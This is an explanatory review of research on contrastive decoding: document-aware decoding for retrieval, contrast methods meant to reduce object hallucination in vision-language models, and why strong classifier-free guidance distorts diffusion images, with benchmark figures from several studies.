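But the divergence can be just as low when the document directly contradicts the model's memory, because it measures only how far the document moved the prediction. Suppose the document about Argentina's World Cups lowers "Two" from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises "Three" from 0.05 to 0.25. The divergence is again about 0.06, and AdaCAD keeps the outdated "Two". At γ = 2, "Three" would have won, with a weight of 1.25 against 0.54. This may explain why AdaCAD trails the fixed strength by 17 points on conflicts. In these two invented cases, any γ between about 1.55 and 1.95 would give both correct answers, but the program has no way to identify that range.

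Other methods also take confidence into account. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) weights the two predictions by how uncertain each one is, to make the contrast less vulnerable to irrelevant documents. *CoCoA* (2025) combines the divergence with measures of confidence.

Tao and Agrawal go further and usually avoid the subtraction. At each token, their method chooses between three predictions:

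1. If the two predictions are similar and the one without the document is confident, it uses that one.
2. Otherwise, if the prediction with the document is even slightly confident, it uses that one.
3. In the remaining cases, it uses a contrastive score.

Only 1% to 2% of tokens reached the third step, and skipping that step on a small sample barely changed the results. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing which prediction to trust.

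The size of that benefit is uncertain. In the main test with misleading documents, the method scored 66.0%, against 36.2% for ordinary decoding. On a 100-question sample with the same model, it scored 31% against 29%, and its lead was less than one point when an AI judge did the scoring.

### Do the gains hold on newer models?

They hold in part, and they are smaller. Lee and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families, all trained to follow instructions. Their counterfactual passages state something false, while their ordinary passages state the truth. The table shows the average change in score compared with ordinary sampling:

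| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding, γ = 2 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Two separate contrasts | +7.2 | +0.8 |

The fixed strength still helps most on counterfactual passages and hurts most on ordinary ones. Doubling its contrast to γ = 3 increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

The last row is the method Lee and colleagues propose, which uses two contrasts. The first replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The second keeps the instruction but swaps in a passage from another question, and is half as strong as the first. Changing the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so the first contrast can be strong without affecting many ordinary answers. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary sampling.

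On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding raised the six models' average from 56.9 to 62.4, much less than the 28 points LLaMA-30B gained in 2023. The scoring rules differ, but newer models also use documents better without context-aware decoding. Simply telling the six models to follow the passage, even when it contradicted their own knowledge, raised the average to 60.3.

In Tao and Agrawal's tests, context-aware decoding improved scores on NQ-Swap when an AI judge graded the answers, but not under exact matching. Compared with ordinary decoding, it raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 64.8% to 71.0% with the AI judge, but lowered it from 51.8% to 51.1% with exact matching.

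*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of seven ways to change how models use documents, including two adaptive methods, COIECD and the one from Kim and colleagues. On the two more realistic of its three datasets, the average effect across relevant, conflicting and irrelevant documents was close to zero. The method from Kim and colleagues helped with irrelevant documents but did worse on conflicting ones, and none of the seven handled both relevant and irrelevant documents well.

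None of these studies applied the subtraction to a leading closed model, because the method needs next-token probabilities that those models' providers generally don't expose. But the underlying problem also occurs in newer, larger models. When Tao and Agrawal gave GPT-5.2 misleading documents, with no contrastive decoding, it no longer gave some of the correct answers it had given without the documents.

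High scores on conflict tests can also reward false answers. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that NQ-Swap and NQ-Synth measure only faithfulness to the document. FaithEval, one of the tests that Lee and colleagues used, has passages that support a false answer and counts that answer as correct. Context-aware decoding raised the score from 63.6% to 73.7%, so the models gave the false answer more often. Following the passage is useful when it corrects outdated knowledge in the model, but harmful when the passage is wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend checking passages retrieved from sources outside a system's control before applying the method.

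## Does contrasting a clear image with a damaged one reduce invented objects?

Models that describe images often mention objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. In one example from Leng and colleagues, a model described a painting of a dog in a chair and added a dining table and a fork. Chairs, tables and forks often appear together in training pictures, so the model may have followed that pattern instead of the image.

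Contrastive methods are meant to remove invented objects by subtracting a model's predictions for a damaged image from its predictions for the clear one. The first tests reported large gains, but later control experiments showed that most of those gains had other causes. In several tests, the best-known method made models invent objects more often.

### Three ways to damage the baseline

Three methods have received the most scrutiny. They differ in how they make the baseline prediction worse:

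- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from Leng and colleagues, adds random noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image alone and adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". It comes from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID), from Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, works inside the model, which reads an image as a series of visual tokens, each representing part of the picture. After the first few layers, SID keeps only the 10% of visual tokens that receive the least attention. These mostly show areas unrelated to the question.

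All three also use the plausibility constraint to discard unlikely tokens. Most of the tests below use γ = 2.

### The first results

POPE tests for object hallucination with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present, and half name one that is absent. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, from the most common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the image ("adversarial").

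CHAIR compares the objects a caption mentions with those that annotators marked in the photograph. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are invented. Lower scores are better for both.

On random POPE questions about COCO photographs, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%, and ICD raised that of another model, InstructBLIP, from 80.7% to 86.4%. Both baselines used random sampling, where a model that assigns "No" a 90% probability still answers "Yes" one time in ten. Huo and colleagues also compared SID with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and reported that SID lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.6% to 44.2%.

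### More "Yes" answers

POPE accuracy penalizes missed and invented objects equally. A model that misses many objects can therefore improve its score by answering "Yes" more often, even if it also invents more objects.

For example, in the supplementary results from Leng and colleagues, VCD with greedy decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random questions from 87.1% to 88.5%. The share of present objects that the model recognised rose from 76.3% to 84.6%. But the reported precision and recall imply that the share of absent objects it wrongly reported as present also rose, from 2.1% to 7.6%.

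Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced this shift to the damaged input. On the same kind of question, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" 39.2% of the time with the clear image, but only 28.2% of the time with VCD's noisy image and 23.6% with SID's reduced set of tokens. The damage mostly made the model miss objects, although it was meant to make the model invent them. In one case, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture, and its count fell to three, two and then zero as noise increased. With VCD, the model still answered four.

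Subtracting a prediction that favours "No" pushes the result towards "Yes". Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "No") are −0.5 with the clear image and −2 with the damaged one. At γ = 2, the combined log-odds are 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = 1. The probability of "Yes" rises from 38% to 73%, whether or not the object is there.

Contrasting a clear image with a damaged one, as VCD does, helps only if the model was answering "Yes" too rarely. On random COCO questions, VCD raised the share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from GQA, another image collection, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

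To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on COCO, in per cent:

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
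| VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Instruction to say "Yes" | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Close calls become "Yes" | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 |

The close-call rule beat VCD on all three sets. It also failed in the same place, scoring only 76.4% on the adversarial GQA questions.

### How much comes from the plausibility constraint

Random sampling is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions, and the plausibility constraint partly fixes this. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gives "No" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a phone that isn't in the picture, so random sampling would wrongly answer "Yes" 8.8% of the time. With the usual threshold of 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the answer is always right. At this threshold, with only two possible answers, the constraint removes any answer with a probability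 below one in eleven.

Yin and colleagues then applied the constraint without any contrast. On random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.6% with plain sampling and 85.4% with either the constraint alone or ICD. ICD and the constraint alone had the same accuracy, to one decimal place, on all six question sets from COCO and a third collection, A-OKVQA, so ICD's contrast apparently added nothing there.

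VCD scored 87.8% on the random COCO questions, so the constraint accounts for less than half of its gain. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gains under sampling to the constraint, but that claim is too strong for this case. The shift towards "Yes" can explain much of the rest. On the adversarial COCO questions, where answering "Yes" is riskier, VCD scored 81.1% and the constraint alone scored 81.8%.

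The earlier papers showed signs of this. Huo and colleagues found that without the constraint, VCD and ICD did worse than plain sampling on random questions (83.3% and 82.7%, against 84.9%), while SID still scored 87.2%. Leng and colleagues varied the contrast strength and the constraint on the hallucination tasks of MME, a broader test of image understanding. Quadrupling the contrast strength raised the total score by about 8 points, while tightening the constraint from 0.1 to 0.5 raised it by 43.

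### Does the contrast separate invented objects from real ones?

A general push towards "Yes" could still be useful if it didn't make the model answer "Yes" more often about objects that aren't in the image. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*.

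With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" correctly 3,453 times and wrongly, inventing an object, about 260 times. An AUC was calculated from how far the contrast moved the log-odds of "Yes" for each answer. Here, the AUC is the chance that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen wrong answer further from "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct one. A contrast unrelated to hallucination would have an AUC of 0.5.

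| Method | AUC | Average shift, invented objects | Average shift, real objects | Invented answers pushed further towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's result is indistinguishable from chance. ICD usually shifts answers in the right direction, but its two averages differ by only 0.11, while the typical answer is 3.16 from the point where "Yes" becomes "No". SID separates the groups best, but it still shifts most invented answers in the wrong direction.

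The test could have detected a useful contrast. Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from a classifier's estimate of whether each object was present, and the shift had an AUC of about 0.89.

They also replaced the contrast with a single constant, added to the log-odds for every question. The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best of the three methods. They chose the constant on the same questions, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions leaves little room for luck. The last column below uses each method's own average shift as the constant, with no tuning. The two middle columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and share of "Yes" answers:

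| Method | Accuracy | Present objects recognised | Absent objects claimed | Accuracy with the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | 76.7% | 5.7% | |
| VCD | 85.0% | 83.2% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| ICD | 85.0% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 85.9% | 80.2% | 8.4% | 86.4% |

VCD more than doubled the number of invented objects. For VCD and SID, accuracy improved when the shift was held constant across questions, so its variation had been lowering accuracy. A positive constant shift can't remove invented objects either, because it can only turn "No" into "Yes".

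### Why the subtraction misses its target

The log-odds of "Yes" can be written as b + e, where e is the evidence from the image and b is everything else, such as a general tendency to answer "No". With the damaged input they become b′ + e′. The contrast therefore adds

(b − b′) + (e − e′)

The first part acts much like a constant. Only the second part can distinguish a real object from an invented one, and it disappears if the run with the damaged image still has the evidence.

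This happens with ICD, which doesn't alter the image. Bendre and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal state whether an object was present. In ICD's damaged run, the AUC was 0.940, so e′ is close to e and the subtraction cancels most of the useful information.

For VCD and SID the figures were 0.777 and 0.799. Bendre and colleagues call these almost as good as the clear run, but the damage removed some evidence, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that the image itself caused the error, for example because a stool might look enough like a chair to make the model answer "Yes". Noise hides the stool too, so e′ falls and the contrast strengthens the wrong answer. Yin and colleagues similarly argue that many hallucinations come from misreading the image, whereas VCD is based on the assumption that they come from expectations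 about language.

The ideal damaged run would keep the cause of the error and lose everything else. SID was designed with this goal, and Huo and colleagues found that discarding all the visual tokens after the first layer worked less well than keeping a few unimportant ones. Some methods remove the image entirely. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes one called M3ID. Removing the image prevents real evidence from cancelling, but it also removes misleading evidence, so the stool would still be a problem.

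### Invented objects in captions

Captions don't have a "Yes" bias, but the choice between sampling and greedy decoding still matters. Bendre and colleagues captioned 500 COCO photographs with three models and measured CHAIR-S, in per cent. VCD and SID use sampling here, with a constraint of 0.1:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
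| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. On the two newer models, the constraint alone achieved over 90% of greedy decoding's improvement, and adding either contrast made the captions worse. SID beat the constraint alone only on LLaVA-1.5, by 1.6 points, or eight captions in 500.

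Another control suggests that a gap of this size means little. Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, the score was 51.4% with random numbers in place of VCD's contrast and 51.5% with them in place of SID's. The two-point improvement over the constraint alone is probably chance, because random numbers can't contain information about the image.

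They also checked whether the contrast raised or lowered the scores of object names among the ten most likely tokens at each step. Across three methods and three models, only SID on LLaVA-1.5 clearly showed the intended pattern: scores rose for 58.7% of the real objects and fell for 61.2% of the invented ones.

It remains unclear whether SID helps when it uses greedy decoding itself. Huo and colleagues reported that it does, but Yin and colleagues found the opposite on LLaVA-1.5, where CHAIR-S rose from 21.6% to 24.9%. The two tests may not be comparable, since Yin and colleagues' scores are much lower overall, perhaps because their captions were shorter.

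Contrast may also cause errors indirectly, by making captions more descriptive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCOR* that five contrastive methods all increased the share of descriptive words. They then had a model continue captions from either a plain opening or one with extra description but no extra objects. The continuations were equally long, but 31.7% of those from the descriptive opening contained an invented object, compared with 20.0% of those from the plain one.

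CHAIR has its own blind spot. It recognises only 80 kinds of object, so an invented lamp, for example, doesn't count.

### A more direct test

CONCOR was designed to avoid these complications. Chen and colleagues showed models 2,000 COCO photographs, each with a list of five objects. In the main test, only one of the five was in the picture. They recorded the scores before applying the plausibility constraint, and checked whether the contrast raised the true object's score more than the scores of the false ones. A general push towards "Yes" has no effect because "Yes" isn't an option.

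They also tested AvisC, a fourth method, which alters the visual tokens according to the model's attention. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Questions where the contrast favours the true object | Accuracy, γ = 2 | Accuracy, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

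A stronger contrast helped the two methods that almost always favoured the true object and hurt the other two. SID made large corrections in both directions. At γ = 2, it fixed 288 wrong answers and made 81 right ones wrong, while ICD fixed 135 and made 8 wrong.

VCD also fails this test, never improving accuracy across four models and two question formats. The results for the other methods are more favourable than those from Bendre and colleagues, partly because the tests make different comparisons. CONCOR compares objects within one picture, while the AUC compares "Yes" answers to different questions about different pictures. A contrast could rank the objects in a picture correctly and still push most answers towards "Yes".

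ICD's success also depends on the model. With the larger version of InstructBLIP, ICD favoured the true object in only 5.6% of single-answer questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. SID and AvisC improved accuracy in all eight settings.

Subtracting the damaged run can favour the true object at a high rate without correcting any mistakes. If that run gave all five objects the same score, subtracting it would only magnify the model's existing preferences, favouring the true object wherever the model already preferred it. The counts of fixed and spoiled answers are therefore more informative than this rate.

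### Controls for new methods

Together, these studies suggest several checks for any method that claims to reduce invented objects:

- **Greedy decoding.** The method should beat the same model with greedy decoding, since beating random sampling is too easy.
- **The constraint alone.** If the method uses a plausibility constraint, it should beat that constraint without the contrast.
- **Two error rates.** Results should separate missed objects from invented ones, and count how many correct answers the method spoils.
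- **An uninformative replacement.** The contrast should beat a constant on yes-or-no questions, and random numbers of similar size in captions.

Evaluations of newer methods have met some of these standards. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) compares its method with greedy decoding, reports accuracy gains of up to 10.2 points on POPE, and checks whether the share of "Yes" answers moves closer to balance. This addresses the first control and part of the third, although a constant shift could also improve the balance. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) compares its method with regular decoding and VCD, using sampling and a constraint of 0.1, so any gain over regular decoding could come partly from the constraint.

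The question remains open despite these critiques. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods published a month after the paper from Bendre and colleagues, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. The evidence against contrastive decoding also comes from small models. Bendre and colleagues analysed the "Yes" shift in only one model, LLaVA-1.5, and tested captioning on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The largest models in the other two studies had 13 billion.

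## Why does strong guidance distort generated images?

Guidance in an image generator pushes each picture away from the baseline prediction, and the push can continue after the picture fits its label. Mild guidance makes images sharper and easier to recognise, but strong guidance exaggerates their typical features, makes them resemble one another and oversaturates their colours. Several theories explain parts of this damage, and they conflict mainly because they assume different baselines. A recent account also casts doubt on the usual explanation of why mild guidance helps.

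### Two predictions at every step

At each step, a diffusion model's network predicts the noise in a picture, which is equivalent to predicting the clean picture. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is their average. This average is blurry when there is a lot of noise and nearly a finished picture when there is little. The program therefore moves only a short way towards the predicted clean picture before predicting again, and usually repeats this for ten to a few hundred steps. Flow models predict the direction to move in instead, but guidance works the same way. Many current generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and convert it to pixels at the end.

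Classifier-free guidance also needs a prediction without the label, which the network learns from training examples with a blank label. Ho and Salimans found that blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and that 50% worked worse. To generate an image, the program does the following at each step:

1. It predicts the clean picture with the label, and again with a blank label.
2. It starts from the blank-label prediction and travels γ times the distance to the labelled one.
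3. It moves the noisy picture a short way towards the resulting point.

At γ = 4, the guided prediction overshoots the labelled one by three times the distance between the two.

An earlier method, classifier guidance, used a separate image classifier to calculate the push. Ho and Salimans worried that this resembled an attack on the classifier. Small changes to an image can raise a classifier's confidence without improving the picture, and common measures of image quality also rely on classifiers. Their own method also improved those measures, without using a classifier for guidance.

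### Variety traded for fidelity

Two of those measures behave very differently as γ rises. FID compares a large set of generated images with real ones, using features from an image-recognition network. It gets worse (higher) when the images look wrong, and also when they lack variety. The Inception Score rises when a classifier recognises each image with confidence. Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 small images at each setting with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

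| γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both the FID and the Inception Score. By γ = 2, the FID is worse than with no guidance, while the Inception Score is still rising. The rise is weak evidence of quality, because guidance favours pictures that are easy to classify, and such pictures get higher Inception Scores. At γ = 4, the images have visibly saturated colours.

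The choice of measure matters as much for newer models. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) searched for the best constant γ for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. It was 1.6 for FID and 11.5 for CLIP's score of how well the image matches the prompt. For recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the generated ones cover, the best value was 1, meaning no guidance. CLIP's score is the closest of these measures to PMI, so its best γ is unsurprisingly the highest.

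### Why the samples don't follow the formula

Guided images generally don't come from the tilted distribution p(y|c)^γ · p(y)^(1−γ), which the common score suggests and the strawberry calculation used. The program combines its predictions while the picture is still noisy, and tilting two noisy distributions gives a different result from adding noise to a tilted one.

In the strawberry example, with γ = 2 and the broad baseline, the tilted distribution has a mean redness of 1.14 and a variance of 0.57. Adding noise with a variance of 1 leaves the mean at 1.14 and raises the variance to 1.57. Adding the same noise to the two original distributions before tilting them gives a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1.25. Guidance follows the slope of this last distribution, so it doesn't reverse the process that adds noise to the tilted one.

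For this example the equations have exact solutions, assuming perfect predictions and very small steps. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step and others add none, and the two kinds end up in different places:

| γ = 2 | Mean redness | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Real strawberries, for comparison | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted distribution | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| Sampler with fresh noise | 1.25 | 0.44 |
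| Sampler without fresh noise | 1.38 | 0.25 |

Both samplers overshoot further than the formula suggests and lose more variety.

Bradley and Nakkiran showed in their 2024 predictor-corrector paper that the two kinds of sampler produce different distributions and that neither draws from the tilted distribution. As Pfrommer and colleagues summarise it, guidance with fresh noise and very small steps alternates between an ordinary denoising step with the label (the predictor) and a small random move, at a fixed noise level, towards the tilted distribution of noisy pictures (the corrector). Many corrector moves at one noise level would bring the samples close to that distribution, but guidance makes only one before the noise level changes.

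Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Angle Domain Guidance* that Bradley and Nakkiran's exact result covers only one-dimensional normal distributions centred on zero, so it describes changes in spread but not overshoot. Bradley and Nakkiran also tested mixtures of two clusters numerically and found a similar mismatch.

### Overshoot and saturated colours

Overshoot begins at the first step. Pure noise contains no information about the final picture, so the best prediction without a label is the average of all pictures, and the best prediction with one is the average for that label. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, put the overall average at zero and the label's average at μ. The guided prediction is then γμ. At γ = 3, the first step moves toward a point three times as far from the overall average as the label's average is. Later steps correct some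 of this error, but not necessarily all.

PMI can keep rising as an image moves away from real pictures. *Angle Domain Guidance* gives an example with two equally common labels, whose pictures form clusters centred at 1 and −1, each with a variance of 1. A point at 1,000 almost certainly belongs to the first label, so its PMI is 1 bit, the maximum, although no real picture lies near it. A typical picture at 1 has a PMI of 0.82 bits.

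Guidance is more likely to distort some classes than others. The same paper defines a surface class as one whose average lies at an outer corner of the region spanned by all the class averages. It proves that, when clusters have equal spread, guidance moves an image from a surface class further outwards than unguided sampling from the same noise would. The proof doesn't cover a class surrounded by others. If strawberries are among the reddest things in the training data, for example, guidance is more likely to distort them than a fruit of middling colour.

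In latent models, this outward movement makes the numbers in the latent larger. On 100 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the latent's norm (its overall size) grew with γ, and larger latents decoded into more saturated images. This correlation doesn't prove that larger latents cause the saturation, but methods that limit the size of the prediction remove most of the extra saturation.

Some of the damage comes from using too few sampling steps. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, generated images at γ = 9 with different numbers of steps and scored them with ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. The score rose from −1.14 with 5 steps to 0.82 with 20. Colour saturation fell only from 0.589 to 0.476, still far above the 0.283 they measured at γ = 3 with 10 steps.

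Extra steps also show that guidance itself causes part of the distortion. When Peng and Ma increased the number of steps from 20 to 50 on ImageNet, FID improved from 3.58 to 2.39 at γ = 1.5 but worsened slightly from 6.22 to 6.52 at γ = 2.5.

### Should overshoot vanish in high dimensions?

Simulations by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues seem to contradict this, because the overshoot almost disappeared in 200 dimensions. The researchers calculated that the overshoot, relative to the distance between clusters, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Images have many thousands of dimensions, so the overshoot should be negligible.

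But their clusters also move apart as d grows. Each lies √d standard deviations from the midpoint, which is 1.4 in two dimensions and 14 in 200. This separation stops the push, which would continue even in high dimensions if the clusters stayed close together. Real labels often do overlap, since a photograph of a husky can look much like one of a malamute.

The three-stage study by Jin and colleagues predicts lasting distortion, but its baseline is a single normal distribution, the same crude kind that Pfrommer and colleagues use. The different baselines therefore explain most of the conflict, but it is still unclear which baseline real models resemble.

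Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues measured the gap between the two predictions in several image models and found that it grew and then shrank during sampling, as in their simulations. They rescaled each curve to run between 0 and 1, so the curves show when the gap shrinks but not how much of it remains. They also found that changing the guidance schedule can improve both FID and recall, so ordinary guidance has not reached the ideal result in these models.

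### How guidance removes variety

Most prompts allow several typical versions of a picture, or modes. A request for a clean bathroom might produce one with a large window or one without. The three-stage study by Jin and colleagues follows what happens to these modes as the noise falls:

1. Direction shift: with heavy noise, the modes are indistinguishable. Guidance pulls every picture towards γ times their average, in which common modes count for more.
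2. Mode separation: with less noise, each picture heads for one mode. Guidance leaves a region from which pictures still reach a rarer mode, but after the first stage few pictures are in it.
3. Concentration: with little noise, guidance draws the pictures within each mode closer together and removes small differences.

Experiments on image generators tested the first and last stages. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps produced mostly large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance produced more varied layouts. Another experiment paused a half-finished picture of a futuristic city, added slightly different noise to several copies, and then continued generating them. With strong guidance in the late steps, the flying cars came out nearly identical, and the average squared difference between the copies was 0.0025, compared with 0.0103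 under weak guidance.

These tests support the mechanism better than they support the claim that more guidance always reduces variety. On the study's diversity measure, constant guidance scored 1.07 at γ = 3 and 1.08 at γ = 9. Distorted colours and shapes may count as variety on this measure.

Peng and Ma show how guidance can reduce a mode's share of samples even when all modes are equally common. They placed eight clusters around a circle and sampled from a label that covered three neighbouring ones. The middle cluster received 34% of the samples without guidance and 69% at γ = 3. It has clusters with the same label on both sides, so a sample there is less likely to belong to a different label and has a higher PMI. In a second test, the label covered two clusters, one about twice as common as the other, and guidance reduced the rarer one's share from 32% to 17%. Ho and Salimans had warned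 that lost variety could matter most for kinds of image that are already underrepresented in the data.

The theory from Pfrommer and colleagues predicts the favoured mode differently, as the one the sampler would produce if it started from zero instead of random noise. They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two modes, such as a subject facing left or right. Starting from exactly zero often produced garbled pictures, so they used noise with its coarse structure removed. As γ rose, more of 512 samples fell into the predicted mode, but some variety remained even at high γ.

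Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that this collapse has a limit. The three-stage study sets no such limit on how tightly pictures concentrate within a mode, and the difference again comes from the baseline. Pfrommer and colleagues give each cluster the same spread as the baseline, and in the strawberry table guidance didn't reduce the spread when the variances were equal. In the three-stage study, each cluster is narrower than the baseline, which adds contraction. Pfrommer and colleagues call the assumption of equal spread unrealistic because a real baseline should be broader, so the collapse in real models may exceed their limit.

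The findings about the late steps are harder to reconcile. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues argue that guidance has no effect once an image's class is determined, and they cite an earlier finding that switching it off below a certain noise level didn't change FID. The city test found that late guidance had a clear effect. Both results could be right, because FID compares whole sets of images and may not detect nearly identical cars in two of the images.

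### Does guidance work by amplifying the label?

All these theories treat guidance as a way to strengthen the label, but a similar push improves images even when there is no label. In 2024, Karras and colleagues replaced the blank-label prediction with one from a smaller or less-trained version of the same model, given the same label. This method, called autoguidance, can improve quality without reducing variety, according to a summary by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues.

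Karras and colleagues proposed that the weaker model makes the same mistakes as the stronger one, only larger, so moving away from the weaker model's prediction cancels them. Backour and colleagues tested whether guidance reduces mistakes. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its published setting of γ = 4.5, guidance increased the error in the predicted clean picture at every step, by up to a factor of four. For most of the models they tested, the γ that minimised this error was 1 or below, even though the guided images looked better.

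Backour and colleagues start from the fact that an average varies less than the things it averages. If the strawberries' redness has a variance of 1 and the added noise also has a variance of 1, the best predictions of the original redness have a variance of only 0.5. A sampler with perfect predictions and infinitely many small steps would recover the missing variation, but real samplers make imperfect predictions in a limited number of steps. The researchers propose that guidance restores this variation. The predictions of two imperfect networks differ partly at random, and they differ most where the true picture is most uncertain. Multiplying that difference by the right amount gives a prediction that varies as much as real pictures do.

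γ can therefore be chosen by finding the value at which guided predictions have the same total variance as the data. This rule needs some example images and the model's predictions for noisy versions of them, but no generated images. It gives γ = 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the published setting is 7.5, and 4.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where it is 4.5. Across eleven models for images, video, audio and motion, the rule's values and the published ones had a rank correlation of 0.96.

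In an informal study with 41 raters, people also preferred the rule's setting, γ = 4.14, to the settings that score best on automatic measures. Their ratings imply that they would pick its images about 73% of the time over images at γ = 1.6, the best setting by FID, and about 59% of the time over images at γ = 2.4, the best by a newer version of FID. The margins of error overlap in the second comparison.

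Two further results favour this account over error correction. Backour and colleagues pushed Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from CommonCanvas, a similar model with different training data, and then did the reverse. Both directions improved the images, even though at most one of the models can be the worse one. Every blend of the two did worse than either model. When the researchers restored the missing variance with random noise that did not depend on the picture, every measure got worse, so the extra variation must have the right shape as well as the right size.

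Guidance restores variance but also reduces variety. The rule concerns variance across many different noisy images, while variety depends on what happens to similar ones. A fixed pair of networks makes nearly the same error on similar inputs, and guidance enlarges that shared error, pushing those images towards the same mode. When Backour and colleagues simulated this with one shared pattern of errors, the samples gathered in fewer modes while staying close to real data.

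The variance account doesn't rule out an effect from the label. The paper proposing it compared the gap between the two predictions on ImageNet with the network's own error at each noise level. With heavy noise, the squared gap was about fifteen times the error and was almost entirely information about the label. Guidance at those levels made FID worse. With less noise, the gap was smaller than the error, and guidance improved FID by 4% to 10%. The label therefore seems to cause much of the early distortion, while the difference in quality between the predictions seems to produce much of the later benefit. The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out the information in the label, which may explain why classifier-free guidance works in only one direction.

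Pfrommer and colleagues' theory leads them to a related expectation that guidance may become less useful if models become better at generating images without a label.

### Guiding only in the middle

The simplest remedy is interval guidance, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses γ above 1 only at intermediate noise levels, which avoids the early pull towards an exaggerated average and the late loss of detail. It adds no computation, but someone has to choose where the interval begins and ends.

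It works best on models that take a class label. In tests by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, it improved FID from 2.23 to 1.69 and recall from 0.582 to 0.598 for EDM2-S, an ImageNet model. For a text-to-image model, FID barely changed (8.60 to 8.58) and recall fell slightly. Another text-to-image model did better with guidance throughout.

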